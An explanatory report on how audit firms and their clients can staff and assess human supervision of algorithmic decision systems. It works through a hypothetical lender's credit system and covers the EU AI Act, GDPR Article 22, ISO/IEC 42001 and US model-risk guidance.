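# Building the capacity of audit firms and their clients to supervise algorithmic decision systems

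## What supervising an algorithmic decision system involves

An algorithmic decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people or cases. Banks use them to approve or refuse credit, employers to rank job applicants, and public authorities to decide who is entitled to benefits. Many use rules learned from past cases by machine learning, while others apply rules written by a programmer. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, covers both kinds. The EU's AI Act is narrower because an AI system, as defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*, "infers" from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. A simple scorecard may therefore fall outside the Act even though it can wrongly refuse people loans.

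Because the mistakes of these systems fall on individuals, laws and standards increasingly require organisations to put competent people in charge of watching them.

A hypothetical lender receives 20,000 loan applications a month. Its system decides 18,000 of them alone and refers the other 2,000 to human supervisors, each with a recommendation to approve or refuse. A supervisor makes the final decision. Of these 2,000 recommendations, 100 (5%) are wrong, and nothing on the screen marks them. A recommendation is wrong if it departs from the lender's own credit policy, correctly applied to the true facts. The system may have read a yearly salary as a monthly one, for instance, or counted a debt that the applicant had already repaid. A default alone doesn't show that a recommendation was wrong, because the lender may have had every reason to grant the loan.

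Nobody looks at the 18,000 automatic decisions before they take effect, and some of those will be wrong too. The EDPS warns against assuming that the system always keeps the safe cases and refers the doubtful ones, because software can register high uncertainty and decide anyway unless its designers built an explicit mechanism for handing the case to a person.

### Who does what

The provider develops the system or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The audit firm's client organisation uses the system, and EU law calls it the deployer. If the lender bought its software from a vendor, the vendor is the provider. But the AI Act's definitions also cover putting a system into service "for own use", so a lender whose own engineers built the system holds both roles and has no outside provider to ask when the scores look odd.

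Supervisors are the people the client organisation assigns to monitor the system and intervene. Much of the literature calls them overseers. The EDPS prefers "operators", which can cause confusion because the AI Act uses that term for companies and other bodies, such as providers, importers and deployers. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) notes that the role typically goes to domain experts, who know the field well enough to judge the outputs, or to people with special training in detecting AI failures. At the lender, experienced loan officers would be the obvious choice.

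A loan officer's work changes when they start supervising an algorithm that makes the decisions. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often went through every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as learning where the system was weak and checking there. The loan officer will be similarly tempted to reassess every application.

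Auditors examine the system, or how the client organisation manages it, and report on it without running it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against existing standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. Internal auditors work for the organisation they audit. They can help its developers improve a system before release, but outsiders trust their findings less, partly because organisations rarely publish them. External auditors come from audit firms, standards bodies, research groups or civil society, and in the EU also from notified bodies, which member states designate to check certain high-risk systems. External auditors are independent, but Verma and colleagues point out that if they audit a system after deployment, they may find a harm that has been spreading for a while.

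### Supervising and auditing

Supervising an algorithmic decision system involves monitoring it and intervening in it, whereas an audit ends with a report. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one natural person, typically one with the authority to influence what the system does or the effects of its actions. A person who can only watch, or whose stop button does not work, does not meet the paper's standard.

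Suppose the lender's system overlooks half of a self-employed applicant's income and recommends refusal. A supervisor who notices the error overrides the recommendation, replacing it with her own decision, and the applicant gets her loan. In the autumn, an auditor samples the spring's referrals, checks how many such errors the supervisors caught, and reports the results to the lender's management. The applicant already has her decision by then, but the report may change how the lender treats later applicants if management acts on it. If the auditor also corrected individual decisions, the next audit would partly examine the auditor's own work.

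In the EDPS's view, an external audit should cover human supervision of the system as well as the software: how far people depend on the system's output, whether they have enough time and information to intervene, whether their training works, and whether the organisation welcomes challenges to the system.

Some activities, such as checking a sample of past decisions, can be part of either supervision or auditing. The EDPS describes this kind of check as a form of oversight for organisations that handle too many cases to review each in advance. Whether it counts as supervision depends on the position of the person doing it. An employee who is responsible for the system's daily operation and can have it changed is supervising, even if the decisions in the sample are a month old.

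### Three layers of oversight

The lender's supervisors see 2,000 of 20,000 applications, one at a time, and some faults will never be visible to them that way. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a division of oversight work that takes this into account. The paper came out of a 2025 seminar and has twenty authors, from fields including computer science, psychology and law. It separates a task layer, where the system and its users do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene in it. It argues that the oversight layer usually needs at least three layers of its own.

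Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, which a person can halt, change or override before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks at how the system behaves over many cases, and the remedy is to recalibrate, retrain or redesign it, or to change the way people work with it. Compliance oversight enforces the organisation's legal and contractual obligations. At the lender the three could look like this:

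| Layer | Who | What they look at | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Supervisor with lending experience | One referred application, its documents and the recommendation | Accept or override the recommendation; report a suspected pattern |
| Systemic | Credit-risk analyst | Approvals, refusals and overrides across all 20,000 applications, by month and by group of applicants | Change the rule for referrals; have the model corrected; stop the system |
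| Compliance | Compliance officer | Reports from colleagues, complaints from applicants, the lender's legal and contractual duties | Order a correction; suspend the system for some or all applicants |

Suppose the system undervalues the earnings of seasonal workers. A supervisor comes across three such cases in a week and overrides all three, which helps only those three people. She cannot tell how many seasonal workers the system refused among the 18,000, so she reports the pattern to the analyst, who can compare refusal rates for the whole group and send such applications to a human until the model is fixed. The compliance officer separately decides whether the lender has broken a rule and must do something for the people it has already turned down.

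Gaube and colleagues work through a similar case in hiring, where a system scores recorded job interviews and performs worse when the sound is poor or English is not the applicant's first language. A hiring manager can ignore the score for one applicant. A technician watches the scores of whole groups, and either the technician or a compliance officer can stop the scoring module. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down the roles and decision thresholds, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The lender faces the same risk because both its analyst and its compliance officer can stop the system, so it needs to record which of them should do so in which circumstances.

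Each layer is a role, and one person may hold several. A supervisor who decides a referred application is both doing the lender's ordinary work and overseeing the system. A compliance officer's role can look much like an internal auditor's, except that the compliance officer has the power to suspend the system.

Researchers define human oversight differently. Sterz and colleagues treat monitoring a system's performance as an additional duty that an overseer may have, not as part of oversight itself, while Gaube and colleagues put much of it in the systemic layer. Markus Langer and Kevin Baum co-wrote both papers, so the difference is probably one of wording rather than substance. The wider definition is safer for the lender. Under the narrower one, it could staff the referral desk well and call its oversight complete while nobody looked for patterns in nine tenths of its decisions. But the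 evidence for the layered scheme is thin. Gaube and colleagues applied it on paper to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, where it helped them spot gaps in responsibility. They did not measure whether organisations that adopt it catch more errors.

### Competence, and what it cannot replace

Competence is knowledge and skill that a person can apply to a defined task, and they demonstrate it by performing that task. A certificate or ten years in lending makes competence more likely but does not prove it. The task has to be specific, because someone who judges individual loan applications very well may be unable to interpret a chart of refusal rates. The EDPS gives the credit scoring of mortgage applicants as an example where oversight might work only if the supervisor has expertise in finance.

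A competent person also needs authority, time and information, and an organisation can withhold any of these. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used software to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but they had too many clients and too little training, the display made it hard to judge whether a category fitted the person, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

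Supervision also depends on the supervisors' motivation. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments, staff could in theory override the automated debt notices and, according to the EDPS, understood them well enough to do so. But management's targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees passed notices on without proper review. The EDPS also cites a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

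Sterz and colleagues bring these points together in four conditions for effective oversight: the power to make a difference, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions (which fatigue or boredom can undermine), and intentions that fit the role. Competence contributes mainly to the second. Article 26 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, similarly lists competence, training, authority and support separately. California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, gives 1 January 2026 as the effective date of the state's rules on automated decisions. Under those rules, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a human counts as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If the lender's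 supervisors merely click "accept", the 2,000 referrals may count as automated decisions under that rule, whatever the lender calls them.

When a supervisor misses errors, the lender should find out what the supervisor lacked before booking a training course. If the screen shows a score and a recommendation but no payslips, even a skilled supervisor can't tell that the system got the applicant's income wrong.

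### Automation bias and the two rates

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence that it is wrong. It can cause supervisors to fail even when everything else is in place, and it can turn a recommendation into a decision. The EDPS uses researcher Ben Wagner's term "quasi-automation" for cases where a human formally makes the decision but is influenced by a system's recommendations. Its example is Durham Constabulary in England, which in 2017 deployed a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they often followed the tool.

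Two rates measure how well supervisors handle recommendations. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that they override, and the false-override rate is the share of correct recommendations that they override. If the lender's supervisors override 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 38 of the 1,900 correct ones, their hit rate is 60% and their false-override rate is 2%. That leaves 78 wrong decisions, including 40 errors that they missed and 38 that they introduced. The lender needs both rates because a supervisor who overrode everything would have a hit rate of 100% but would also override all 1,900 correct recommendations.

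Organisations often use simpler measures. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides as examples of measures for oversight. The error detection rate is close to the hit rate. The frequency of overrides is easy to collect but not very informative on its own, although the EDPS treats a constant need for intervention as a sign that the system was not fit for use in the first place.

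An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS comments that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgment was. The agreement rate alone cannot resolve those doubts. At the lender, flawless supervisors would override the 100 wrong recommendations each month and accept the 1,900 right ones, so they would agree with the system 95% of the time. Supervisors who accepted all 100 wrong recommendations and overturned 100 right ones would have the same agreement rate but send out 200 wrong decisions a month. The lender can tell these two teams apart only if it knows which recommendations were wrong.

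## Establishing what the law and standards require of supervisors

Before the lender hires or trains anyone, it needs to know which rules apply to its supervisors and from what date. In the EU, the main ones are the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, matters to a lender that wants a certificate. US banking regulators have issued guidance on models, and its test for the people who check those models is useful elsewhere too.

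### Whether the AI Act applies, and when

The AI Act's duties on human oversight cover only high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring. A provider can exempt a listed system by assessing for itself that the system poses no significant risk, and no authority reviews that assessment before launch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call this a protection gap, because a provider may argue that its system merely supports a human decision even though the human over-relies on it. The lender's provider can't use this exemption because it excludes systems that profile individuals, as credit scoring does.

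A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that human involvement cannot change the purpose and area for which the provider intended the system. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are still open to revision.

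The lender has until 2 December 2027 to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties. Its original deadline was 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU attributed the change to delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements.

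A system already in service when the duties start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. An auditor should ask when the lender put its system into service and what it has changed since. The amended article gives no threshold for a significant change, so a lender that retrains its model every quarter should take legal advice rather than assume it is exempt.

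### Five things the system must let a supervisor do

Article 14 binds the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Paragraph 4, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what supervisors must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. If the provider knows that the system handles self-employed applicants badly, the lender's supervisors need to know it too.
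- Remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system gives recommendations.
- Interpret the output correctly. A supervisor who sees a score of 640 must know where the cut-off lies and how much a difference of ten points means.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely. At the lender, a safe stop would probably leave new applications waiting for a person, instead of refusing them all by default.

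This list doesn't require a human to approve every decision. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use, so the 18,000 automatic decisions don't breach Article 14 merely because nobody reviews them first. But the monitoring on the list must cover those decisions too, and at the lender the credit-risk analyst is responsible for it.

Providers can meet Article 14 by building a measure into the software, such as a stop button, by identifying a measure for the client organisation to carry out, or by doing both. For example, the lender's vendor might specify in its instructions that a second person should check every refusal of a seasonal worker.

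### The four conditions in Article 26

Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the client organisation to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The organisation must meet all of these conditions, so excellent training does not make up for a supervisor's lack of authority.

The Act does not define "necessary". Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading the paragraph together with Article 14, which gives the lender concrete criteria. Competence then means that a supervisor can do the five things Article 14 lists with this particular system. Training covers what even an experienced loan officer won't know, such as how the system reads income and where it tends to fail. A supervisor has authority if she can override a recommendation without a manager's approval. Support is the vaguest of the four,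 but it almost certainly includes access to the applicant's documents and time to read them.

The client may organise its own staff and resources as it likes, but it must use the system according to the provider's instructions, including by carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. It must also monitor the system and suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

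If EU financial services law already regulates a bank's internal governance, complying with those rules counts as fulfilling the monitoring duty. This concession doesn't extend to paragraph 2, so the bank still needs competent, trained, authorised and supported supervisors.

Client organisations must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months, which could be too short for an audit. If an auditor arrives in October to sample the referrals made in March, a lender that keeps only the legal minimum may already have deleted the logs. Banks must keep their logs with the records that financial services law requires. Other lenders should agree a longer period with their auditor, subject to data protection law.

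### AI literacy after the 2026 amendment

Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025 to all AI systems, whether high-risk or not. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, roughly the knowledge and skills to use AI in an informed way. Since July 2026 they have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". The duty also covers contractors and others who operate the system on the organisation's behalf.

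The new text adds that organisations need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of AI literacy. White & Case's summary still refers to "a sufficient level", but those words are no longer in the article. The EU says a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. Even the old duty was fairly lenient, since the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* confirmed that employers did not have to measure what their staff knew.

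Article 26(2) is stricter than Article 4 because it concerns the people the organisation assigns, whereas Article 4 concerns the organisation's efforts. Suppose the lender runs a sensible half-day course and one supervisor still can't interpret the scores afterwards. The lender has probably met Article 4. But once Article 26(2) applies, the lender would breach it by putting her on the referral desk, because she lacks the necessary competence.

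The 2026 regulation left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025) had noted that users of high-risk systems must meet Article 26 whatever Article 4 requires. More detail may follow, because the Commission must now also issue guidelines on Article 26. The earlier wording did not mention Article 26; artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* shows both versions.

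### Who answers for automation bias

The AI Act mentions automation bias only in Article 14, as part of the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division of responsibility does not match the causes of the bias. Psychologists have linked it to the design of the screen and the information on it, which the provider controls, but also to workload, tiredness, training, accountability and the social environment, which depend largely on the client organisation.

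The lender's vendor might display a warning about over-reliance above every recommendation, while the lender allows its supervisors only 90 seconds per application. The supervisors would then know about automation bias but have no time to open the payslips. Laux and Ruschemeier reject the narrow reading that such a warning fulfils the vendor's duty, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They warn that providers may treat the duty as mere notification. They also think it plausible that Article 26(2) obliges client organisations to enable awareness of the bias, as far as they control its causes.

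The Act partly remedies this mismatch. A provider can identify a maximum caseload as an oversight measure, and the client must then respect it. But a provider has little commercial reason to set a limit that makes its product more expensive to use, and it may not know how its customers staff their desks. Where the instructions don't mention caseload, "necessary support" in Article 26(2) seems broad enough to cover it, so an auditor can criticise the 90-second target on the ordinary meaning of the text, without relying on a theory about automation bias. If the lender built the system itself, it has both sets of duties, so the division between them hardly matters.

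Laux and Ruschemeier's point about overcorrection deserves more attention. The Act names automation bias but not the opposite bias, so a provider could comply by making supervisors suspicious of everything. If a campaign against automation bias raised the lender's false-override rate from 2% to 10%, supervisors would override 190 correct recommendations a month instead of 38. Those 152 additional mistakes would outnumber the system's 100 errors, so the campaign would do more harm than good even if supervisors caught every one of those errors.

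Proving a breach is difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the occurrence of automation bias could itself be evidence that the provider or client failed in its duty. That seems too strict, because Article 14 requires what is appropriate and proportionate, and even a well-run team will sometimes follow bad advice. They accept that a single decision rarely proves anything. A supervisor who approved a wrong refusal may have over-relied on the system, or she may never have received the relevant payslip. They think a court would have to rely on experts, who could examine what the organisation told its supervisors and check the time stamps for signs of inattention.

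A supervisor also needs to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and misses the threshold. The employer may still judge the process fair, and EU non-discrimination law relies less on statistics than on context. The problem is smaller for many of the lender's errors, such as reading a yearly salary as a monthly one, because they can be checked against a correct answer. But deciding whether the lender treats seasonal workers fairly is as difficult as deciding whether the hiring process is fair.

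### Meaningful intervention under the GDPR

The GDPR already applies to the lender, even if the AI Act's dates change. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a loan refusal does. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on either exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

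The 18,000 automatic decisions therefore need a valid exception, and the lender needs people who can reconsider them on request. If one in a hundred of those applicants asks for a review, supervisors will have 180 more cases a month.

Whether Article 22 applies to the 2,000 referrals depends on whether the decisions were based "solely" on automated processing. The idea of "meaningful intervention" comes from guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, not from the text of Article 22. Under the guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Like Article 26(2), the guidelines concern whether the organisation chose a suitable person, but they also cover what that person did in the individual case.

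Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that complying with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, including their conditions for human supervisors, does not rule out a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use when deciding on loans. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment, a decision counts as automated if the score was decisive for the outcome, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise.

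That conclusion is a sound warning, but it's less certain how far the ruling applies to the lender, because it concerned a score that an outside agency supplied and the lender's recommendations come from its own system. The lender's best protection is a record of what each supervisor looked at and why she agreed. But even with records, Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human actually made a decision.

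The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. According to White & Case, these were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendment entered into force, so the lender should check the current text of Article 22 before relying on it.

### The competence clause of ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary unless a contract requires it. Clause 7.2, which follows the pattern of other ISO management system standards, requires an organisation to determine what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance, and to ensure that they have it through suitable education, training or experience. If there is a gap, the organisation must act to close it, for example by training or hiring, and evaluate whether the action worked. It must also keep documents as evidence of competence.

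The ISO/IEC 42001 requirement is in one respect more demanding than the AI Act's literacy duty, because a certified lender has to check whether its course had any effect. It is also broader than Article 26(2), since it covers the analyst and the developers as well as the supervisors. Its weakness is that the lender decides what each role requires. If the lender decides that supervisors need a secondary-school certificate and a one-hour video, and keeps records of both, an inattentive auditor may find nothing wrong. A careful auditor will ask how the lender made that decision and whether the training and qualifications fit the work. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for certification bodies. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself show that the lender complies with Article 26.

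### Effective challenge in US banks

American banks have worked for years with the idea of "effective challenge", which comes from a 2011 Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve described it as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. According to the letter, it depends on "incentives, competence, and influence".

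On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, which many articles and training courses still cite, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulators also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. The new guidance still calls for effective challenge, in slightly different words. The people who carry it out now need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence in the organisation to bring about change.

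The new guidance is much less binding. It contains no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it does not cover generative AI, agentic AI or simple rule-based programs. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) notes that the regulators plan a request for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

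Effective challenge concerns the model, so it applies more to the lender's credit-risk analyst than to the supervisor at the referral desk. An analyst who shows that the model undervalues seasonal income, and gets the model changed, has challenged it effectively. The guidance also advises lenders that bought their software to learn how the model works and compare its outputs with real outcomes, even if the vendor withholds the code and data.

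This test requires independence, which Article 26(2) doesn't mention. If the analyst's bonus depends on how many loans the system processes, she may have the competence and authority that the AI Act requires and still prefer not to examine the system's decisions too closely.

### Duties and evidence

None of these texts sets measurable requirements for supervisors, such as a minimum hit rate, a number of training hours or a maximum caseload. The nearest thing is a rule in Article 14 that at least two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition, though there are exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The technical standards planned for the AI Act may eventually add detail. Until then, the lender has to set its own thresholds and record its reasons, so that an auditor can judge both whether the thresholds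 are sensible and whether the supervisors meet them.

The texts rarely specify evidence either. The right-hand column below suggests what an auditor could reasonably ask for.

| Duty | Who bears it | Evidence that would show it met |
|---|---|---|
| Enable supervisors to understand, interpret, override and stop the system (AI Act, Article 14(4)) | Provider | Instructions that list known weaknesses; a live demonstration of an override and a stop |
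| Enable awareness of automation bias (Article 14(4)(b)) | Provider; on Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, the client too | Screen design and training material; both hit rate and false-override rate |
| Follow the provider's instructions, including its oversight measures (Article 26(1) and (3)) | Client | A list matching each measure to the person who carries it out |
| Assign competent, trained, authorised and supported supervisors (Article 26(2)) | Client | Results on defined tasks; training records; written powers and examples of their use; caseloads and access to documents |
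| Keep automatic logs for at least six months (Article 26(6)) | Client, where it controls the logs | Complete logs for a sample of past cases |
| Support AI literacy (Article 4) | Provider and client, each for its own staff | A record of measures taken for each role |
| Avoid solely automated decisions, or rely on an exception with its safeguards (GDPR, Article 22) | Client | Case notes showing what the supervisor considered; time stamps; requests for review and their outcomes |
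| Determine, ensure and document competence (ISO/IEC 42001, clause 7.2) | Client, if it adopts the standard | Requirements for each role, with reasons; an evaluation of whether training worked |
| Provide effective challenge (US guidance, not enforceable) | Bank | Critical findings about the model and the changes that followed; reviewers' reporting lines and incentives |

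## Matching skills to supervision tasks

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the lender has to work out for itself what competence is "necessary". It is safer to start from the mistakes the system can make and ask what a person would have to notice, know and do to correct each one. A job title or a line such as "good understanding of AI" in the job description is not enough to define that competence.

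Suppose the system reads a shop assistant's yearly salary of €30,000 as monthly and recommends a loan she can't afford. The cue is the mismatch between the income the system used and the income on her payslip. The intervention is to override the recommendation and refuse the loan, or offer a smaller one. To catch the error, a supervisor has to read a payslip, find the figure the system used, and know enough about wages to doubt that a shop assistant earns €30,000 a month, none of which requires knowledge of machine learning.

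Other failures show up elsewhere and call for other knowledge:

| Failure | Cue | Intervention | Knowledge and skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system counts a debt that the applicant has repaid | A settlement letter that contradicts the credit file | Override the recommendation | Reading credit files; knowing that they can be out of date |
| The applicant is unlike the people in the training data | Income from abroad, say, or no credit history at all | Decide the case without the score | Knowing which borrowers the model learned from; assessing a file from its documents |
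| The system undervalues seasonal earnings | A high refusal rate for the group; several similar overrides in a week | Send these applications to a person; have the model corrected | Comparing groups fairly; judging whether a gap could be chance |
| Predicted risk no longer matches actual defaults | A calibration chart | Recalibrate the model or stop it | Reading the chart and knowing what it leaves out |
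| The system's refusals breach a legal duty | A complaint, or a report from a colleague | Suspend the system for the people affected; reopen past decisions | Non-discrimination and data protection law; seeing the pattern behind a single complaint |

The lender can compile such a list from the provider's instructions, old complaints and past overrides. It will be incomplete, so whoever discovers a new failure should add it.

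### Five preconditions

A supervisor may have every skill in the right-hand column and still miss the error. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which overseers collect cues until they have enough evidence to step in. This works only if the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the overseer must also be capable of acting, and the action must be feasible.

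In the example of the repaid debt, the information isn't available to the supervisor if the settlement letter sits in an archive she can't open. If 30 of the month's 100 wrong recommendations are of this kind, the supervisors' hit rate can't rise above 70% except by luck, however good they are.

If the letter is on page 14 of a scanned attachment, the information is available but she may not detect it. Gaube and colleagues list poor screens, too little time, lapses of attention and gaps in training as possible reasons. If she finds the letter, she then has to interpret it, which means deciding whether to believe it or the credit file. Clear standards and feedback on how earlier cases turned out help her decide. Lenders find this feedback hard to provide because applicants they refuse never get the chance to repay.

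Gaube and colleagues define capability to include authority, willingness to act, a correct grasp of the situation and coordination with other overseers, as well as skill. Feasibility depends on the effort, cost and risk of the intervention. The analyst may have permission to stop the whole system, but she will hesitate because doing so would leave up to 18,000 applications a month waiting for a person. Sending only the seasonal workers' applications to a person is much more feasible, provided somebody has built that option.

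A skills profile can deal with detection, interpretation and part of capability, but the lender has to fix missing documents and unworkable interventions in other ways.

### The oversight template and the hiring case

Gaube and colleagues also offer a template for documenting this. The first part describes the work being supervised: the task and its risks, the AI system and its known failure modes, the people who use it, and the organisation around them. The second part describes the oversight: its goals and tools, the overseers' competences, authority and responsibilities, and the reporting lines between them. The third part sets out how overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. An organisation completes the second and third parts separately for each of the three layers it is responsible for (real-time, systemic and compliance).

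The prompts are examples, so users can drop or add fields. Gaube and colleagues found that no one person could fill in the template well. The task required people who work with the system every day, people with technical expertise, and people who know AI governance and ethics.

The hiring example, a system that scores recorded job interviews, shows how the skills supervisors need follow from the ways a system can fail. The scoring module, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, works from a transcript, so transcription errors can lower an applicant's score. The hiring manager therefore gets a tool that warns of poor sound and a high word error rate, and needs training in judging applicants and interpreting the score. The technician has a dashboard of benchmarks and fairness measures and needs to know how to read them. The compliance officer must be able to tell whether a reported problem is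 a fairness issue.

All three sets of skills look sensible, but Gaube and colleagues found responsibility diffused across two overseers. The completed template gives every overseer the same instruction to act according to their training, duties and discretion, and to document by reporting to the other layers. So the technician and the compliance officer could each report a problem to the other and wait for the other to act.

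More training would not fix that. The lender's written profiles need a sentence such as: "The analyst suspends automatic refusals for a group of applicants when the agreed limit is passed; if she has not done so within two working days, the compliance officer suspends them." The two-day deadline is invented, but the sentence needs to include a deadline.

### A skills table for the lender

The lender needs four profiles. The supervisor at the referral desk is the case reviewer, and the credit-risk analyst who monitors all 20,000 applications is the performance analyst. The compliance officer keeps her earlier role. Above them, an accountable manager answers for the use of the system and decides who does what.

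*Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) supports splitting the skills in this way. It gives the example of a hospital, where one person might monitor the system's technical functions overall while doctors judge individual outputs.

| Role | Abilities required | What the role can leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Case reviewer | Work out what an applicant can afford from payslips, tax returns and bank statements; trace a mismatch to the figure the system used; recognise an applicant unlike the training data; explain what a score near the cut-off means; describe a suspected pattern precisely enough for the analyst to search for it | Statistical tests; building or retraining models |
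| Performance analyst | Read a calibration chart and say who is missing from it; compare refusals and overrides across groups of applicants; tell a change in the applicants from a fault in the model; propose the narrowest remedy that works | Decisions on individual loans; whether a difference between groups is lawful |
| Compliance officer | Connect a reported pattern with a legal duty; ask the analyst for the right comparison and notice when the answer misses the point; decide which past applicants need a new decision | Producing the statistics |
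| Accountable manager | Set limits for intervention and name who acts on them; weigh the harm of continuing against the cost of stopping; question a report in which the hit rate or the false-override rate has moved | Reading individual files; the inner workings of the model |

Anyone who holds two of these roles needs the abilities in both rows.

A calibration chart compares predicted risk with the actual default rate. If the system gives 1,000 borrowers a 10% chance of default and about 100 of them default, it is well calibrated at that level. If 200 default, it underestimates the risk. But the chart covers only people who got a loan. The lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a system that wrongly turns away seasonal workers can still appear well calibrated. To be competent for the role, an analyst must understand this limitation as well as how to read the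 chart.

The table could go on for pages because, as Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, there is no end to the requirements one could set for overseers, at any level of detail. The lender can keep the profile practical by including an ability only if a failure on its list requires it and someone could watch a person do it. This rules out "understands machine learning" but allows "picks out, from ten files, the applicants whose circumstances the training data did not cover".

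### How much machine learning a case reviewer needs

The case reviewer's row contains a lot about lending and little about machine learning. The evidence broadly supports this emphasis, though it is patchy and much of it comes from other kinds of work.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an AI coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, so participants could find it only by reading the code, thinking through the requirements or running their own tests. The six who rated themselves beginners in Python corrected 16.7% of these defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the seven advanced ones 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

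The groups at both ends are very small, and frequent users of AI agents don't necessarily know how the agents work. So the result is a reason not to recruit reviewers for their enthusiasm about AI, but it doesn't show that teaching reviewers about the model is pointless.

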